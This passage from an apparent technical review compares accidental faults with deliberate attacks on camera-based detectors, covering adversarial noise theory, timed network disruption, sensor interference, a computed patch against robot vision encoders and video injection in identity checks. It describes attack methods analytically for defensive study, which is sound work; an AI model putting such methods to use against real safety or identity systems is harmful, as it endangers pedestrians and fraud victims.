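The best argument for the reliability view is that these faults are common and measurable, and engineers already have ways to handle them. None of these studies counted attacks, so the claim that faults outnumber attacks is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the crossing, where every frame goes through lossy compression and winter nights are long.

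From a few weeks of a link's logs, an operator can also learn its loss rate, the usual length of a run of losses and the times of day when it slows down. These numbers have to come from the link itself because links differ widely. Of the six real connections that Chang and Fu copied, four lost no packets, while the mobile networks described above lost 13.8% or more.

With those measurements, the operator can set a service target for how often the system must be good enough. *ASTRA* (Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues, 2026) did this with two street cameras above a New York intersection and up to eight simulated ones. Its software tries different resolutions and frame rates, picks a combination that balances accuracy against delay, and searches again every minute or two. It met its limits on both accuracy and delay more than 90% of the time. That may be enough for counting traffic, but a pedestrian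 warning system that misses its limits one time in ten needs a safe way to fail.

Ghasemi and colleagues couldn't label live video by hand, so they compared the detector's output with its output at the highest resolution and frame rate. This comparison reveals damage from compression, but not from a dirty lens, because a dirty lens also degrades the highest-quality video.

Monitoring is hard because a picture's apparent quality is a poor guide to whether a detector can use it. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues, 2024) checked almost 40 standard measures, including peak signal-to-noise ratio, against detection on compressed images. The correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The detector's confidence is also unreliable. *AQuA* (2021) found that distorted frames cause wrong answers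 with high confidence, which a confidence threshold doesn't remove. A better check would be to periodically send a labelled test clip over the same link and count the missed pedestrians.

Evidence on training with degraded data is mixed. Chang and Fu replaced about half of a model's training videos with network-damaged copies. This recovered 3.0 points of accuracy when 20% of packets were lost. In simulations of real connections, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.4 points. None of six other defences fully restored accuracy.

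Training works better in a system where each lost packet removes only its own piece of information. *Watch from sky* (2022) splits one neural network across drones, which send each other features, and randomly deletes some of these values during training. Accuracy then fell by less than five points even when a link lost 80% of its packets. In *QUEST* (2023), roadside equipment sends a car a separate description of each object. With 70% of the descriptions missing, the car's detection score fell from 39.4 to 25.9, still well above the 17.8 it scored without any.

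Video codecs can also be designed to tolerate packet loss. *GRACE* (2023) trained a neural codec on streams with missing packets. Compared with the best methods based on redundant packets, the codec cut the number of undecodable frames by 95% and the time video spent frozen by 90%. A city with ordinary H.264 cameras can't easily switch to such a codec, and for a fixed camera, a wired connection may be the simplest remedy.

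### Averages and the assumption behind them

Yang and colleagues write the developer's problem in a form that suits this whole approach. Let h be a type of damage drawn at random from a fixed collection H. With L, θ, x and y as before, the task is to:

minimise the average of L(θ, h(x), y) over h drawn from H and over the data

Treating input noise as a data-quality fault means weighting the most harmful case by its probability, unlike in the worst-case view. A fault that would blind the detector but occurs once in a million hours barely affects the result.

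Treating input noise as a data-quality fault is sensible only if the noise doesn't depend on the model or react to the defence. Rainfall doesn't depend on which detector the city installs, and a router drops packets whether or not they carry images of a pedestrian. Under that assumption, a failure rate measured this winter is a fair estimate for next winter, and a fix that halves it should keep working. A defence such as sending redundant packets may make a crowded link drop more of them, but the extra losses still don't depend on which frames matter. Somebody who jams the link whenever a person steps onto the crossing breaks the assumption, even if the operator sees only lost packets in the logs.

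## How chosen noise differs from chance noise and network faults

Two noise patterns that each move every value in a picture by exactly eight brightness levels, up or down, are the same size in any of the usual norms. But an attacker who chooses the directions to fool a particular model can make the changes' effects on its score add up, which may hide a pedestrian from it. When coin tosses decide the directions, these effects mostly cancel and the score hardly changes.

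### Adding up and cancelling out

Suppose a model's score is the average of all d values in the image, so that every value has the same weight. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the score by ε. With coin tosses, about half the values go up and half go down. The sum of d coin tosses, each counted as +1 or −1, typically ends up about √d away from zero, so the score typically moves by only

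ε · √d / d = ε / √d

Aligned noise therefore shifts the score about √d times as far as random noise of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. If ε is eight levels, aligned noise moves the average by eight levels and random noise moves it by about 0.02. To match an aligned change of one level, random noise would have to change each value by about 388 levels, but an 8-bit value can change by at most 255.

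Under an L∞ limit, the gap is largest when the weights are equal. In general, aligned noise shifts a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and random noise shifts it by about ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. For the earlier three-pixel detector, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, those shifts are 3.5ε and 2.3ε, a ratio of 1.5, which is a little below the √3 that equal weights would give. Under an L2 limit, the attacker can change the pixels with large weights more, and the ratio is √d whatever the weights are.

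Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for all linear classifiers. They compared the smallest perturbation that changes a label with the largest random noise that changes it at most a chosen fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1%, their bounds imply that the random noise is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as large as the smallest perturbation, or roughly 120 to 410 times as large for the 224-pixel image.

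They also measured the ratio on classifiers that told handwritten 4s from 5s. For a linear classifier, the smallest harmful perturbation had an average length of 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97, 12 times as long. These images have 784 values, so √d is 28 and the ratio is 0.43√d, well within the bounds. Two classifiers with curved decision boundaries gave ratios of about 11 and 10, so the effect also occurs in nonlinear models.

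### Controlling part of the input

Many attackers control only some features of the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, modelled this by drawing m patterns at random and letting the attacker mix them in whatever proportions are worst for the classifier. The attacker's noise is confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space.

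Let r* be the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that changes the label when the attacker controls everything. Its length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Let r_S be the smallest one that works within the subspace. The theorem is that, with high probability,

‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

Suppose an attacker can add noise only within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. Projecting the most harmful direction onto that subspace keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length, and so roughly √(m/d) of its length. The attacker therefore needs noise roughly √(d/m) times as large to move the input as far in that direction as an unrestricted attacker could.

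| Patterns the attacker controls (224 × 224 colour image) | Noise needed, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| All 150,528 | 1 |
| 10% of them | 3.2 |
| 1% of them | 10 |
| Ten | 123 |
| One, chosen at random | 388 |

An attacker who loses 99% of the available directions needs noise only ten times as large. Since the smallest harmful perturbations are often far too faint to see, noise ten times as large may still be invisible. The estimate is accurate once the attacker has at least a few hundred directions left, but it is much looser when only one remains.

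For a linear classifier, the theorem needs no further conditions. A neural network's decision boundary can bend, and the result then holds only if the boundary is nearly flat close to the image. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by fitting balls against the boundary. At each point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Leaving out a correction that is close to 1 when m is large, the condition is

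κ · ‖r‖ ≤ 0.2 · m/d

where ‖r‖ is the distance to the boundary with a particular rival class. If the attacker controls 1% of the directions, the smallest ball must have a radius at least 500 times that distance. The condition applies to each nearby rival class separately, so it permits sharp corners where three classes meet. When it holds, the noise needed stays between about 0.9 and 1.45 times the estimate, apart from the same correction.

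Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image classifiers, from LeNet, a small early network, to VGG-19, a much larger one from 2014. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the smallest harmful perturbation, and divided that perturbation's size by the predicted size. The ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.01 with a quarter of the directions available, and between 1.04 and 1.10 with 1% available. It varied more for individual images, especially small ones.

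They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked flat except where several classes met. The accuracy of the predictions is further indirect evidence that the condition holds. A nearly flat boundary is consistent with the earlier finding that networks are far from linear between a clean image and its altered version, because a network's score can rise and fall unevenly on the way to the boundary.

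The √(d/m) factor applies only to the L2 norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker could change only a random selection of the pixel values. The test confirmed the √(d/m) factor under an L2 limit, but the factor was d/m under an L∞ limit, so an attacker who controls 1% of the values needs a limit 100 times as high as one who controls them all. The L∞ norm caps each value separately, so the attacker cannot make up for the lost values by changing the others more. Even so, the success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

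Applying these formulas to attackers who work through a sensor and have few controls is an interpretation, because none of the theorems covers sensors. The six-dot lens sticker had 18 free parameters. If these were 18 random patterns, the attacker would need noise about 91 times the distance to the boundary, which would help explain why physical attacks tend to be conspicuous.

The comparison is loose, though, because moving a dot across the lens is not the same as adding more or less of a fixed pattern, so the possible stickers do not form a subspace. Attackers also choose their patterns. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) analyses attackers who pick the subspace themselves, and treats a universal perturbation as the case where m is 1. A single random pattern would need 388 times the minimum noise, but a well-chosen one can fool a classifier on most images while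 staying faint. The random-subspace formula probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker who can study the same equipment in advance. It could understate the difficulty for an attacker whose optics pass only smooth patterns that happen to have little effect on the model.

### Do both kinds of error have the same cause?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random noise and attacks expose the same weakness, although the √d gap seems to suggest otherwise. A model's error set is the set of all inputs it gets wrong. Random noise sometimes moves an input into this set by chance, while an attacker searches for the point in the set nearest to the input. If random noise ever causes errors, some part of the set must be close to the original input.

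To work out how close, they assumed that the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. They then added an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the clean image is

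distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33. So if a model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away.

The random noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 39 for the 224-pixel image, which is roughly 167 times the distance to the nearest error. (Ford and colleagues' own example uses the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where the noise has length 5.54 and the ratio is about 24.) In the 224-pixel image, a perturbation of length about 0.23 is enough to reach the nearest error, and if spread evenly over the picture it would change each value by about 0.15 of a brightness level. An engineer might be satisfied with a model that is right 99% of the time in heavy noise, but the same result implies that an attacker can make it fail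 with a very small perturbation.

Ford and colleagues used the same geometry as the √d results, but in the opposite direction. They worked out the distance to the boundary from a model's errors in random noise, whereas Fawzi and colleagues started from that distance and worked out how much random noise a model can stand.

Researchers tested whether real networks fit the half-space picture by finding the noise level at which each test image produced 1% errors, then using projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the predicted line. In one example, a classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind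 of lemur, at only 0.024. An estimate based on rare errors in random noise can therefore miss a much closer error in another direction.

Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. Suppose noisy copies of a picture land in the error set with probability μ, where μ is less than one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of those copies lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. Errors are as far away as the inequality allows when the error set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The guarantee applies to pictures that are already noisy, such as grainy night footage, but not to the clean picture they came from.

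If the two kinds of error share a cause, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that this was partly true. Training on attacked images made a model more accurate in random noise, and training on random noise made it somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that had already failed against better attacks did not improve accuracy in random noise, so a simple noise test would have revealed their weakness.

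Fog and low contrast were exceptions. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary model was right 85.7% of the time and one trained on attacked images only 55.3%. A model that resisted small changes to handwritten digits handled random noise no better than before. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) went further and concluded from its own benchmark that resistance to attack and resistance to common damage are independent. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) still describes the findings as conflicting.

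*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent explanation. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts have to share directions, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference stays small on natural images because they activate few concepts at once. An attacker can choose noise that activates combinations of concepts natural images never contain, which chance noise rarely does.

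Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks whose internal geometry they could calculate. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to those predicted from that geometry, where 1 means identical, while random directions had a similarity of zero. They present interference as one sufficient cause of vulnerability, alongside others, so their result does not refute Ford and colleagues.

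The case for a shared cause is good for noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, such as camera grain in low light, but much weaker for network faults. None of these experiments includes packet loss, which freezes the picture or smears part of it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the √d result to other random noise, including sparse noise and noise correlated between pixels, but for linear classifiers it assumes that the model's weights point in a random direction. Lossy compression may well break that assumption, because it removes fine detail, which detectors often use.

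Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy images and tested it on pictures with severe random noise. It was 57% accurate, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files. A person can barely see the difference between the two sets. Nobody designed the compression to fool the model, so a small accidental change can occasionally do as much damage as an attack.

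### Random noise as a control

Testing random noise under the same size limit can separate the effect of choosing the noise from the effect of its size. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in a study of attacks that aim to delay a system. The attacker knows the detector's internals and can change each pixel value by up to eight levels. The chosen noise creates phantom objects, which overload the tracker, the software that follows each object from frame to frame. A tracker compares every new detection with every object it is already following, so its workload grows with the number of detections.

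The main experiment used one fixed pattern per detector, computed in advance, and 593 frames of real driving video that were not used to compute the patterns.

| Detector | Detections per frame, clean | Detections per frame, with pattern | Tracker time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 (nano) | 6.0 | 9.1 | × 1.25 | × 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 (nano) | 5.9 | 14.2 | × 1.59 | × 1.24 |
| RT-DETR (large) | 22.8 | 65.4 | × 2.22 | × 1.22 |

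The delays were modest. In a separate test at eight levels, most of the trackers still finished every frame within the 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, the worst combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

For the control, the researchers counted detections on six frames. The clean frames averaged 7.5 detections. Two kinds of random noise, both limited to eight levels, gave 7.3 and 7.7, and the optimised pattern gave 10.5. This is expected from the √d argument, but six frames and one random draw of each kind are very little evidence, and Gu and colleagues call the result "indicative only". They did not time the tracker under random noise or run a control at 32 levels, where random noise might create phantom objects too. The earlier comparison of universal perturbations with random noise of the same size is much stronger evidence.

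An attacker who knows nothing about the model can still do serious harm by adding enough random noise. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) tested a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The robot failed 48% of its tasks on average under smooth random noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. A computed patch on the robot's arm raised the failure rate to 100%. The study did not match the sizes of these changes, so it does not show how much of the difference came from computing the patch.

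### A fault that somebody causes on purpose

An attacker can also cause an ordinary fault deliberately. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) studied this on surveillance systems that look for unusual events, such as a burglary. Their attacker disrupts the Wi-Fi link between the camera and the computer, and needs no access to the video or knowledge of the model.

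The first experiment disrupted the link of a real home security camera. When the camera had too little bandwidth, the video ran in slow motion and its resolution dropped. When the camera lost its connection, the picture froze, and the video sped forward to catch up once the connection returned.

They then imitated these effects on two public collections of surveillance video. Each disruption began at a random moment and lasted 500 frames, about 17 seconds. The video ran slowly for a third of that time, froze for a sixth and played too fast for the remaining half. The table gives the AUC of three anomaly detectors. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random abnormal frame as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

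| Anomaly detector and video collection | AUC, normal video | AUC, disrupted video |
|---|---|---|
| FFPN, Avenue | 0.85 | 0.684 |
| FFPN, ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| MNAD, Avenue | 0.885 | 0.74 |
| MOVAD, Avenue | 0.887 | 0.77 |

FFPN and MNAD detect unusual events in video by comparing each frame with a predicted one and flagging poor matches. On the ShanghaiTech videos, FFPN did little better than guessing. Slow motion, fast playback and low resolution worsened the match and caused false alarms. A frozen picture matched the prediction very well, so it registered as normal. In a further test, Mumcu and colleagues placed a long freeze over an abnormal event, and the anomaly score that had revealed the event in the original video no longer changed.

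The paper describes a network attack as "almost indistinguishable from video corruption due to ordinary connection problems". Its experiment supports this, although the paper does not explain how. The experiment simulated the effects and started them at random, so an accidental outage of the same length and shape would have produced exactly the same scores. The table therefore measures how badly these systems handle a poor connection. The attacker makes a difference only in the last test, where the freeze coincides with the event.

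An attacker who causes network faults benefits from choosing their timing, much as an attacker who computes noise benefits from choosing its direction. Suppose the link at the pedestrian crossing freezes by accident for 36 seconds in an average hour. If the freezes are unrelated to the pedestrians, any given moment of somebody's crossing has a 1% chance of falling within one. An attacker who can see the road could freeze the link for the same total time, but choose the moments to hide three or four people completely. A log that records only the total would look the same in both cases.

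An operator might detect the attack by comparing the times of the freezes with the times when people cross, as recorded by a source other than the camera, such as a push button. Repeated coincidences would be suspicious but would not prove an attack. Networks are often busiest when streets are, so accidental freezes may also be more common when people are crossing.

### Why quality scores mislead

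Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) cannot distinguish chosen noise from chance noise, because it squares every change before averaging. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, which are all that the attacker chooses. Both patterns at the start of this section have an average squared change of 64, so the harmless one and the harmful one both score about 30 decibels.

A picture can score even better when part of it has been replaced. The frames from which Hasan and colleagues removed pedestrians scored about 40, although the score inside the pasted boxes was much lower. Comparing the two scores suggests that the boxes covered only about 0.35% of the frame, so the untouched remainder produced the good score. SSIM, which was designed to match human perception more closely, has the same problem. On that measure, the whole frames scored 0.998 out of 1, and the pasted areas only 0.50 to 0.55.

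A monitor that rejected frames scoring below 35 decibels would reject harmless grain and accept a frame with a missing pedestrian. Computing the score also requires the original frame, which a receiver at the far end of a network usually doesn't have.

### Signs of an attack

Checks on the input stream can mistake a network fault for an attack, and they can also miss a real attack. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes an attack that stopped a car's camera and repeatedly sent a picture of a stop sign in its place. One check looked for gaps in the frame numbers. It raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet, and it missed the start of the attack because the attacker had continued the numbering correctly. Another check detected that the false frames were identical and raised an alarm throughout the attack. It would probably also raise an alarm if an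 ordinary fault repeated the last frame.

Computed noise may be easier to tell from random noise by its effect on the model. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) added strong random noise to images before giving them to CLIP. The added noise disturbed attacked images more than clean ones and restored much of the accuracy that the attack had removed, but it gradually reduced accuracy on clean images. This is probably because a computed pattern depends on many small changes lining up, and random noise disrupts them. Adding noise would not repair an image that had lost data on the network.

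*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested whether its detector of attacked images would mistake ordinary noise for an attack. The detector's accuracy was 96.43% with random Gaussian noise. The benchmark also includes blur, fog and JPEG compression, but the paper reports results only for Gaussian noise, which the √d argument implies is the easiest kind to distinguish from an attack.

The table sets computed noise beside deliberate disruption and accidental faults.

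| | Computed noise | Deliberate network disruption | Accidental fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Somebody calculates a pattern that changes the output | Somebody blocks or slows the link | Weather, wear, compression or a crowded network |
| Dependence on the model | Strong: the pattern follows the model's weak directions, though it may also fool similar models | Slight: the attacker needs only a rough idea of how the system treats frozen or late video | None in the fault itself, though some models cope better than others |
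| Timing | Whenever the attacker has access, often in every frame | Can coincide with a chosen event | Unrelated to any one pedestrian, but may follow the weather or busy hours |
| Response to defences | The attacker can calculate a new pattern | The attacker can disrupt the link for longer or at another time | The fault does not adapt, so a measured improvement should last |
| Visible signs | Often none in the picture, but sometimes a strange number of detections | Freezes, jumps and low resolution, as in an accidental fault | Freezes, blocky patches, blur or grain |
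| Remedy | Restrict access to the data path and test the model on worst-case noise | Use a wired or second link, and never treat stale video as an empty road | Repair the equipment, add bandwidth or redundancy, and train on degraded video |

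## Access, knowledge and cost in practice

To attack the camera at the crossing, someone has to get close enough to the equipment, learn enough about it and pay for the attempt. Most attack experiments give the attacker the access and knowledge, and leave out the cost.

### Range, cost and size of sensor attacks

Xiao and colleagues rated the practicality of published attacks on sensors by how much the attacker must know about the sensor beforehand, the longest demonstrated range, and the price and size of the equipment. The table gives their ratings for attacks that falsify a sensor's readings or disable it. Radiated interference reaches the sensor as radio waves through the air, and conducted interference travels along a power or ground wire.

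| Attack signal | What the attacker must know about the sensor | Longest range shown | Equipment cost | Equipment size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound or ultrasound, at microphones | Nothing specific | About 20 m | Under $100 to $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed |
| Sound or ultrasound, at motion sensors | The pitch at which its parts resonate | 7.7 m | From under $100 | Backpack to fixed |
| Laser, to dazzle optical sensors | Nothing specific | Over 10 m | Under $100 to $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed |
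| Radiated interference | The frequency its wiring picks up | Often 10 cm or less, but over 10 m in one case | Under $100 to over $10,000, usually high | Hand-held to fixed, usually bulky |
| Conducted interference | The frequency that disturbs it | Over 10 m | $100 to over $10,000 | Hand-held to fixed |

Radiated interference is the hardest to use outside a laboratory. The attacker has to aim precisely at a vulnerable component, usually from very close, with expensive amplifiers and antennas. In the coloured-band attack on a camera cable, for example, the transmitter was only centimetres from the cable. The one attack that worked from more than ten metres away needed a fixed installation costing over $10,000. More power extends the range but makes the equipment larger, more expensive and more dangerous to the attacker.

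Conducted interference loses little strength along a wire, so distance matters less. But the attacker first has to reach a wire that leads to the sensor, and the ratings don't measure how hard that is.

Dazzling a camera with a laser looks easy on all four measures, but the best ratings don't all come from the same attack. Keeping a beam on a small sensor from far away usually takes a fixed mount, so an attacker with a hand-held laser may not get the longest range. Combining the best range, the lowest price and the smallest device from different experiments produces the kind of favourable threat model that Xiao and colleagues warn about, which makes an attack look more practical than it is.

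The knowledge rating also covers only what an attacker needs to know about the sensor. An attacker can dazzle a camera without knowing anything about it, but the most successful GhostImage patterns required detailed knowledge of the classifier as well.

Equipment costs could fall. Many of the experiments used laboratory signal generators with far more functions than the attack needed, and Xiao and colleagues expect smaller, simpler devices to replace them. The prices of the researchers' equipment are therefore a poor guide to the least an attacker could spend.

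### What outsiders can learn about a model

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what an outsider could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which is what a white-box attacker needs. The share rose to 34.6% when counting all systems that let outsiders submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

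Most black-box attacks need many queries. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Eight of the eleven black-box attack papers that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. They conclude that researchers assume access that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than the 4.8% figure implies, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works under any higher limit, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100.

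These figures describe the access that companies intend to give. An intruder on the roadside computer would have more access, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. Their respondents also volunteered through social media and professional networks, so the percentages are rough.

The answers about third-party models may matter more than the 4.1%. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) said they fine-tune somebody else's model, which means they continue its training on their own data. If the original model is public, a developer could truthfully answer that no outsider has the fine-tuned model, even though anyone can download most of it for free.

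An attacker who has no access to the model can compute noise on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, as universal perturbations did between image classifiers. It is hard for the attacker to find out whether the noise worked on the real target. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them no output, which is close to the situation at the crossing.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system "invisible" if its ordinary users can't tell whether, when or why their input changed anything. One of its examples is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity. In the fourth, a model examines the content of a post. Most attack papers target that model. A spammer who sends it thousands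 of test images is likely to trip the check for automation first, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

### A patch computed from a public encoder

In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one public component to attack world action models, which control a robot by learning both how a scene will change and what the robot should do. Such a model starts with a visual encoder, a network that turns the camera picture into a more compact set of numbers. Developers often build different models on the same public encoder.

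The attacker in this threat model has the encoder's weights, knows how the system prepares its pictures, and has six frames from public demonstrations of a single task. The attacker neither sees nor queries the rest of the model. The attack replaces one fixed square of the picture, about 6.5% of its area, with a computed patch. If E is the encoder, x is a clean frame and x′ is the same frame with the patch pasted in, the attacker's problem is:

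maximise the average of |E(x′) − E(x)| over the six frames and all the numbers in the encoder's output

The search starts with random pixels and improves them with a few hundred gradient steps. It doesn't use the robot's task or actions. The attacker distorts the encoder's description of the scene as much as possible, assuming that whatever depends on that description will fail.

Lu and colleagues computed one patch for LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot tasks, and another for RoboTwin, a set of 50. For comparison, they covered the same area with random pixels. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed.

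| Model and task set | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0% |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0% |
| DreamWAM-uncond, LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM-joint, LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

The random patch rules out the simplest explanation, that the square merely hid something important. Lu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana in a bowl, with 50 trials for each model and condition. The patch reduced FastWAM's success rate from 92% to 0%. The same patch, without adjustment, reduced DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%.

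A small square can do this much damage because of attention, the step at which the encoder combines information from different parts of the picture. Less than 1% of the change lay outside the patch before that step, and about 71% did afterwards. With a random patch, almost all of the change stayed inside the square. When the researchers reset the attention step to its values for the clean picture, the patch had substantially less effect on the robot's actions.

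The attack relies on the victim models sharing a public encoder, so its transfer between them is less surprising than it looks from the table. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the encoder, which is the first stage of each model, but is guessing about the rest. A developer who retrained the encoder might make the patch less effective. The attacker can only make the robot fail, not choose what it does.

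The attack reduces how much the attacker needs to know, but access is as hard to get as before. Under the threat model, the attacker can replace the same square of pixels in every picture before it reaches the encoder. At the crossing, the attacker would still have to get into the camera's data path. Once there, they might not need the city's own detector to compute an effective patch, if its developers had built it on a public encoder.

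### False video in identity checks

Remote identity checks are the clearest case outside research of people replacing a model's input. To open a bank account, for example, a customer films their own face and an identity document, and software decides whether the face is live and matches the document. The customer usually owns the phone or computer used, so a fraudster already has the kind of access that would require a break-in at the crossing.

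The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defined the terms in *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a specification with the number CEN/TS 18099 that it issued in November 2024. In a presentation attack, somebody holds a photograph, mask or screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, somebody replaces the camera's data before the software extracts any features from it. (Despite the similar name, this is different from signal injection, which acts on the sensor itself.)

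CEN also distinguishes the injection method, which is how the false data gets in, from the injection instrument, which is the false data itself. An attacker can, for example, present the software with an imitation camera or intercept the real camera's pictures on their way to the software. The instrument can be an unaltered recording of the victim, an altered one such as a deepfake, or an entirely computer-generated face. Either method can deliver the same deepfake, so a system that learns to recognise imitation cameras may still accept the deepfake if it arrives by interception.

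In *Injection attack* (2025), Kévin Carta, who edited the CEN specification and runs a testing laboratory, explains that fraudsters use injection because good identity checks now easily detect a screen in front of the camera, and because filming a screen makes the picture worse. Injection is easier on a computer than on a phone, where the attacker may need a modified device and experience in reverse-engineering mobile software. Supervision makes it harder on both devices.

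The examples in CEN's table of instruments are recordings, deepfakes, synthetic voices, and generated faces and fingerprints, and none is computed noise. This fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that attackers who can replace the whole input have little reason to keep the change small. Identity fraud is therefore good evidence of attackers in the data path, but very weak evidence that anybody uses worst-case noise.

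Laboratories that follow the specification rate the difficulty of each successful attack. They consider time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to it, access to the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone is watching. They also distinguish finding an attack from repeating it. Sensor researchers could use a similar method, because the ratings by Xiao and colleagues leave out time and skill, and an attack that takes months to find may take minutes to repeat.

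### Official warnings and unfinished standards

*Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 joint paper by the French and German cybersecurity agencies (ANSSI and BSI), treats injection as a serious threat to the European Union's planned digital identity wallet. The agencies warn that injected video may deceive human checkers as well as software, especially if the system doesn't require unpredictable actions. An attacker can repeat the attack remotely and anonymously, at little risk. Identity documents add a further weakness because they were designed to be checked in the hand, and a video can't properly show raised print or a reaction to ultraviolet light.

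The two agencies describe what attackers can do but give no count of attacks. They also found that laboratories have specifications for testing how a system handles false faces, but no equivalent for false documents on video. A European telecommunications standard for identity checks, ETSI TS 119 461, makes testing against both presentation and injection attacks mandatory from the end of 2026. In October, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) described that deadline as still ahead for qualified trust service providers, the companies the EU approves to issue electronic signatures and similar credentials.

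The CEN specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years. Work on an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, began after a vote that closed on December 25, 2024, and brings together ISO's committees on information security and biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Comments on the working draft closed on June 6, 2025, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*. The standard was still in development in July 2026, and Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reported that it would probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing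 against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

Figures for the growth of injection attacks come mostly from companies with something to sell. Carta's slides cite iProov, which sells identity checks, for a 783% increase in 2024, and the analyst firm Gartner for a 200% increase in 2023. Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecast more than 4 billion attacks by 2028 in a market report that is also a buyer's guide. A 783% increase means almost nine times as many attacks, but the slides don't give the starting number. A company that improves its detection will also record more attacks even if the true number stays the same. The figures are consistent with a real and growing problem, but they can't establish how large it is.

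### What attackers do to a phishing detector

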